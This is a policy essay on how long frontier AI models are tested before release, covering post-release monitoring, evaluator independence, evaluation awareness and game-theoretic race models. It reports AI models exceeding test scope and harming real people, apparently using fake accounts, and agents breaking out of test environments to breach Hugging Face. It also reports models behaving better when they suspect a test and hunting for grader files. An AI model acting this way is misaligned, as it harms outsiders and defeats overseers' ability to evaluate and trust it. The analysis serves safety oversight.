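Writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such trust is a poor foundation at this stage. A financial auditor checks accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict is therefore largely a judgement, and other researchers need the evidence to challenge it or develop better standards. Anthropic counters that some of the information would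 help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Publishing more would serve Cotra's purpose best for evidence about behaviour and safeguards, and would be hardest for evidence that reveals how to train a stronger model.

A law could give evaluators the authority they lack, and Amodei's outline for legislation includes embedded evaluators. The law would also have to specify what happens after a bad finding. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

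### Watching a model after release

Serious evidence about a model can still emerge after release. On 4 August, about eight weeks after Mythos 5 came out, AISI reported on a test in which it had asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and ran the test without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

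At a rate of nine in 43, or 21%, ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, so testers needed the right situation more than a large number of runs. The main advantage of monitoring after release is that customers put a model into far more situations than testers can invent. When monitoring reveals a new kind of fault, the developer can search its records for earlier cases, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts.

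A developer can leave more testing until after release if it could undo the harm a model might cause. The August risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines what a model has already done, from blocking measures, such as sandboxes and some classifiers, which prevent the action. If a model deletes a customer's files, a monitor that notices an hour later may still be useful, because the customer can restore a backup. But the same delay would be too long if the model had given someone the missing step for a biological weapon. Blocking measures against that kind of harm have to work on the first day, so they have to be tested before release.

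Monitoring also requires the developer to control the model. OpenAI could not monitor or recall the copies of gpt-oss that people ran on their own computers, so it had to do nearly all of its testing before release.

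## What is lost when testing is shortened

Monitoring cannot undo every harm, so it matters how much a shorter test before release would miss. Much of the public evidence on rushed testing comes from two newspaper investigations of OpenAI.

### GPT-4o and o3

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. The company's leaders had set a May launch date, and staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person familiar with the matter said. Employees generally expected the model to pass, but they complained that OpenAI was treating its new testing protocol as an afterthought at the first big chance to apply it.

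A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had started rehearsing a few weeks earlier and had human evaluators standing by in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The company denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

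That week covers only the tests under the new protocol. Outside red teamers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o for more than two months, so critics and defenders of OpenAI could each cite a correct figure for testing time.

The Financial Times published the second investigation in April 2025. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 but less than a week with o3, according to Windows Central's summary of the report, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. One person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Another, familiar with the o3 tests, said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and called the change "reckless".

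Reported testing times also depend on the tester. METR had access to o3 and o4-mini for at least 15 days. GPT-4's six months of testing overlapped with post-training, so the finished model was tested for less than six months.

The newspaper's sources complained about more than the number of days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had promised to test specially fine-tuned models for misuse, but had done so only with older, weaker ones. A former employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that automation had made its tests more efficient. TechBriefly (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, as saying the company had "a good balance of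 how fast we move and how thorough we are".

### Whether automation makes up for the lost months

The two-month finding allows a rough check of OpenAI's reply. Suppose that half of all such searches would find the capability within two months, and that a search which has found nothing so far is as likely to succeed next week as it was in the first. If t is the length of the test and h is the time in which half of searches succeed, then:

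chance of finding it = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

| Length of test | Chance of finding the capability |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 8% |
| 20 business days | 27% |
| 2 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 88% |

On these assumptions, testers given even the European Code's minimum of 20 business days would probably have missed what GPT-4's testers found. For one week of searching to match six months, automation would have to make testers 26 times as productive. That speedup is realistic for questions a computer marks, but not for a whole evaluation with experts, debugging and approval.

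The calculation probably underestimates present-day testers, though. GPT-4's testers had to work out what to look for, whereas a biology team now starts with ready-made question sets and a list of known dangers. These have surely lowered h for the known dangers, but no ready-made tests exist for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### What has changed since

OpenAI gave METR more time with GPT-5 in 2025 (15 working days) than with o1-preview in 2024 (five). It also fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially before releasing it. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained in 2025 that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. California's SB 53 now requires a public report on the most powerful models.

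The pressure to hurry has grown, however, because releases come more often. Anthropic's autumn models came out five weeks apart on average, and at that pace a six-month test would still be running when the fifth successor was released. A delay also takes up a larger share of a model's time as the company's newest. Two extra weeks of testing take up 4% of that time if the successor is due in a year, but 40% if it is due in five weeks, assuming the delay doesn't push back the successor.

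Shorter tests are easier to justify when releases are frequent, because a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor should share most of its faults, and customers have already spent weeks using the predecessor. But small differences add up over several releases, so a developer that usually runs short tests still needs to run a full one from time to time.

### How haste lowers quality

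Weak elicitation is probably the most serious effect of rushed testing, because the result looks like good news. Testers who run out of time report the best score they have reached, but the model may be capable of a far higher one. The weak results from Gray Swan's earlier attacker against Claude Opus 5 were misleading in this way.

Rushed testing can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time and resources can re-run tests and learn the context, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. A false alarm could delay a harmless model for weeks, so even a developer that cares only about speed has some reason to test carefully.

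With fewer runs, testers are more likely to miss something a model does only occasionally. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the checkpoint solved "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 34% with three attempts and about 3% with ten.

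The same result shows the danger of relying on an earlier checkpoint. AISI published it a month after Mythos Preview's launch, and the newer version clearly outperformed the one AISI had tested before. A longer test of the first checkpoint might not have revealed this, because the model itself had improved. OpenAI's claim that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models may well have been true in 2025, but a developer has to check the similarity for every model.

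Rushed testers also leave odd results unexplained. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company had weeks to follow up on those signs, so a longer test would not have prevented the breach unless someone noticed them and had the time and authority to investigate.

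Some findings come too late to affect the decision to release a model, as AISI's report on Mythos 5's attacks did. These findings can still lead to better safeguards.

All of this evidence comes from individual cases, and in most of them something besides testing time also changed. With little extra work, evaluators could compare test lengths more cleanly by recording their conclusions on days 5, 10 and 20 of the same test. If the conclusions stopped changing after day 10, the remaining days would be hard to justify for that kind of test.

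### When the model recognises the test

Longer testing helps least when a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual.

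Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of how often a model misbehaves, but it does not correct the bias that arises if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 5% of the remaining 4%, or 0.2% of all runs. In 300 runs, they have a better than even chance of seeing none. In 3,000, they will almost certainly see a few cases, but will still measure a rate of about 0.2%. Customers whose requests arouse no suspicion would experience a rate 25 times as high.

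Several groups have measured this suspicion in different ways. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. cheema compares Anthropic's scores for its recent models.

| Model | What the figure counts | Share | Reported by |
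|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests that the model correctly identified | 80% | IAPS |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed that it was aware of a test | 2.3% | IAPS |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which it privately considered that it might be in a test | 29% | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Claude Opus 5 | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice | 32% | cheema |
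| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice | 43% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Cases in which it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% | AISI |

In cheema's comparison, only the figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 use the same measure, and they show an increase. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, released between them, scored 35% and 36%. Even for a single model, the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. Apollo's figure for signs of suspicion inside Mythos Preview was 6.5%, less than a quarter of the figure in the table.

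Opus 4.6's predecessor recognised tests slightly less often, at 72%, but was much more likely to say so, which it did in 11% of interactions.

Training may make models more likely to recognize that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that rates of evaluation awareness were 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names such as "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so it can teach a model to look for the scoring system.

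This problem has already caused a dispute about real results. After Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's test, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better in the same kind of situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or recognised the test. Repeating the test for another month would not settle this, because the models would behave well in it under either explanation.

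Different experiments might settle whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Testers can make the simulated world more convincing, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes. With white-box access, they can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without such access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

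The earlier formula can include this limit. Let c be the share of faults that a method can reveal at all:

chance of finding a fault = c × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

If a method can reveal 30% of faults, and testers find half of the remaining detectable faults every two weeks, a four-week test has a 22.5% chance of finding a given fault. Doubling the test to eight weeks raises the chance only to about 28%, and no test using that method can exceed 30%. With a better method that can reveal 80% of faults, a four-week test has a 60% chance of finding the fault, but shortening that test to one week reduces the chance to less than 25%.

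### The power to stop a release

A thorough test protects nobody if the company will release the model whatever the result. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o therefore deserves more credit than it usually gets. The tests took only a week, but OpenAI had decided beforehand what it would do if they went badly, and had a safer version ready to launch. By contrast, when Apollo did not reach a conclusion on Opus 4.6, there was no agreed consequence.

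Outside evaluators are in a weak position to demand more testing time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that developers control the terms of independent evaluation, which relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. An evaluator that insists on three more weeks, or on a veto, can lose access to the next model.

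Developers sometimes delay their own launches, as Anthropic did until its classifiers were good enough. How often this happens depends partly on where safety staff work within the company. OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for this change, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and is further from the engineering. The drawback is that the people who build a model may also be responsible for launching it on time, which gives them a reason to play down a problem found late.

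The Institute for Security and Technology wants control to centre on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, with less reliance on a single decision before release. Developers would have to justify a model's continued use. A short first test would then be less risky, because a later finding could still lead to the model's withdrawal.

### A model of the race

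Competition can make a developer cut its tests even if its leaders would prefer to keep them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

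Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε:

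- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting as long as the gain is greater than the cost. They stop when the two are equal:

s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if μ ≥ e × n

The next table uses e = 0.5 and μ = 1. Setting μ to 1 means the largest possible difference in capability counts as much as dropping every precaution.

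| Teams | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 60% |

Five teams would all be better off if they all chose complete safety. But if only one team did so and the others stayed at a safety level of 0.4, that team would win about one race in 500.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the five-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 72% if each team knows its own capability, because weak teams take more risks to compensate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency. If everyone's capability is public, the chance of disaster in the five-team example is 67%, and the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of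 1. The leader can therefore take precautions only in proportion to its lead, which fits the situation of companies that publish benchmark scores and are at most a few months apart.

Newer work casts doubt on the idea that secrecy is safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race with no agreements. Over a longer period, a firm has more reason to keep to a slow pace if it can see its rival doing the same.

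### What a shared minimum would change

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a minimum level of safety, but one is easy to add. Suppose a law requires all five teams to choose at least 0.7. Each would like to go lower, so they all choose exactly 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%. Every team gives up the same amount of speed, so the most capable one still wins and each team's chance of winning remains one in five. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.42.

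| Who chooses 0.7 | A careful team's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all choose 0.4) | None is this careful | 60% |
| One team alone | 3% | 59% |
| All five teams | 20% | 30% |

If only one team is careful, it gives up nearly all its chance of winning and hardly reduces the danger, because only the winner's precautions matter and that team rarely wins. This is a strong reason to require a waiting period by law instead of leaving it to each company.

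The minimum would still work reasonably well if one of the five teams were outside the law. Against four rivals at 0.7, the fifth would do best by choosing about 0.63 rather than 0.4. A small cut is enough to give it an advantage, and a deeper one would put at risk a prize it is now more likely to win. It would win about 27% of the time, and the chance of disaster would be about 32%. In this model, a rule can be useful without binding everyone, although the teams that obey it lose some of their chance of winning to the one that doesn't.

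*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches similar conclusions from different assumptions. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and adding firms increases both speed and risk. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects the AI's arrival to leave it worse off. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster, so it may as well try to win. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) adds that companies may therefore support common rules out of self-interest. In the model, when one firm credibly commits to more safety, its rivals slow down too.

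Both models leave out a good deal. Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race that ends in success or disaster, but real developers release many models, learn from each one and can recover from most mistakes. They also assume that a team knows how safe its AI is, which is what the tests are meant to find out.

A legal minimum on testing time also would not guarantee a minimum level of safety. If it applied only before public release, developers would still have an incentive to hurry, because one could win the race with a model that its own researchers were already using. If the rule set only a number of days, a developer could comply with a 20-day minimum by running its usual five days of tests and leaving the model idle for the other 15.
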